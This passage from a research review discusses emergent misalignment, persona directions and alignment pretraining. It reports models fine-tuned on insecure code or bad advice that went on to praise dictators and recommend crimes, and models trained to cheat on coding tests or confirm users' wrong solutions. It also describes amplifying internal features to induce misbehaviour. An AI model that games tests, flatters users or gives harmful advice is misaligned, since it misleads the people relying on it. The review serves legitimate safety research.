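A likely cause is that surprising tokens produce larger gradients. The result complicates the claim that models simply resist content that doesn't fit their existing knowledge, because training on an unexpected statement can change many predictions without giving the model knowledge it can use.

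### From bad advice to general misbehaviour

Existing knowledge may also determine how far a new behaviour spreads. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

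Suppose that every training example is a financial question with a harmful answer. Two rules fit the examples equally well:

- give harmful answers to all questions
- give harmful answers to financial questions and good answers to the rest

The narrow rule has an extra condition, which saves no bits on the training data because all the questions are financial. A two-part code that assumes no prior knowledge would therefore favour the general rule. For a model that already gives good advice, which change is shorter to describe depends on its weights. The general change has a short description if the weights contain something like a single switch between careful and reckless speakers, but the narrow change could be shorter if they store advice on each subject separately.

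Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in work from 2025 and 2026. The general solution was much easier to achieve than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability, according to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if it persists when the weights are disturbed. Both properties suggest that a solution has a short description relative to the existing model, because a small change that tolerates imprecision takes fewer bits to specify. But they measure how easily the network can represent and keep a solution, not the length of its shortest program.

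Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrower solutions by training a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No run produced a model that behaved clearly better on other subjects at an equal or lower training loss. They note that all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space, so the search does not show that narrow solutions are rare.

### Evidence for a switch that already exists

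Nadaf looked for such a switch in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model was given identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The resulting differences in its internal activity pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, with an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

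Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced general misbehaviour from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding these directions to the original model produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of answers. A fixed number of bad examples also affected general behaviour more when Nadaf spread them over four subjects. This fits the idea that agreement across subjects strengthens a general rule, as it did with Joshi and colleagues' artificial agents.

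These results warrant caution because blocking the directions also removed the narrow behaviour the model was trained on, so the experiment did not isolate the general part. The results also all come from one model. In Nadaf's own runs, insecure code led to misbehaviour in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers and the educational version led to it in 4.5% to 8.0%, so the runs did not reproduce the original contrast.

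Nadaf also tested whether the existing weights leave this behaviour unconstrained, which would make the loss unusually flat along the relevant directions. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along those directions as along random ones. The general solution may be easy to reach, but apparently not because changes of this kind have little effect on the loss.

The switch may come from stories in the pretraining text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that harmful fine-tuning strengthens in four open models. Amplifying a single feature made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. They searched a million web documents and linked these features to stories about villains and domination. This makes an origin in pretraining plausible, but the features did not necessarily form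 from the text that matches them.

### Other explanations for the spread

Similarity to the training data may explain much of the effect without a general switch. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared 822 test prompts with the harmful training data, measuring distance by the original model's internal activity. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data).

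Format also mattered. Rewriting requests for advice as code, or code as requests for advice, reduced misbehaviour by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. The internal directions linked to misbehaviour were similar in models trained on medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). These results are evidence against the idea that training on any harmful dataset leads to the same general solution. Existing knowledge still matters, because the original model's representations determine which prompts count as similar.

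Some of the misbehaviour may come from a loss of earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions. They found general misalignment even when the models were trained on the answers users had voted highest, though the lowest-voted answers had a stronger effect. A preference for a general harmful rule cannot easily explain misbehaviour that follows training on good answers.

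The measurements are also easily distorted. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly.

### The same data, a different starting point

The most direct way to test how existing knowledge affects learning is to train different models on the same data. Wen and colleagues took copies of OLMo3 from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

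In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the starting point. They first trained 120 models to show behaviours such as cheating on coding tests or mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question). They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under its training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. Behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default (correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

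They then trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt at all, using ordinary web text. This brought the two internal states closer together. Later training under the playful prompt spread further than it had before:

| Behaviour learned under the playful prompt | Narrowness without the first step (points) | Narrowness with it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
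| Confirming users' wrong solutions | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

This is good evidence that earlier training changes what a model learns from later data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to a default persona that influences behaviour under every prompt. A simpler possibility is that the first step taught the model to ignore the playful prompt, so it had less to associate the new behaviour with. Neither explanation requires a preference for short descriptions.

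A model can also learn narrowly when the training objective encourages it. Penalising departures from the model's original responses under a reference prompt confined behaviours that would otherwise have spread.

### Statements of values in pretraining

Fine-tuning results do not show how a model learns from consistent or scattered statements of values during pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned which values tend to go together and how an assistant should behave. The harmful datasets also all push the model in the same direction, so they contain no conflict for it to resolve. *Believe It or Not* tested only factual claims and lists normative beliefs as a subject for future study.

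The closest pretraining experiment is *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. In two of the four versions, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. Each test question offered a choice between a good and a bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on textbooks.

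| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions (%) | Bad choices, textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good behaviour affected the textbook questions almost as much as the article questions, so the model had learned something more general than how to act in individual situations. The documents about bad behaviour had no such general effect. The models still differed after they were trained as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text made bad choices 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model given documents about good behaviour.

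This shows that statements about behaviour in pretraining can shape what a model does later. It does not show a preference for consistent values, because Tice and colleagues varied the amount and direction of the added text but not its internal consistency. Each question based on an article had about 2,800 documents on one side, so frequency could explain the result. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) has the same limitation, since all its added documents favoured animals. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several other studies that mixed synthetic documents into pretraining or the stage after it to instil values.

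A direct test of whether language models favour consistent content would train them on equal numbers of documents from two opposing sides. In one version, the documents on the opposing side would all apply a single rival principle, and in the other, their judgements would follow no pattern. The test questions would need a fixed list of answers so that the overall share favouring each side could be measured. No published pretraining study appears to have done this. *VAL-Bench* (2025) suggests that disagreement in the training text could determine how firmly a model holds a belief, making "vaccines are good for society" firmer than "technology is an inherent good", but it does not test the idea.
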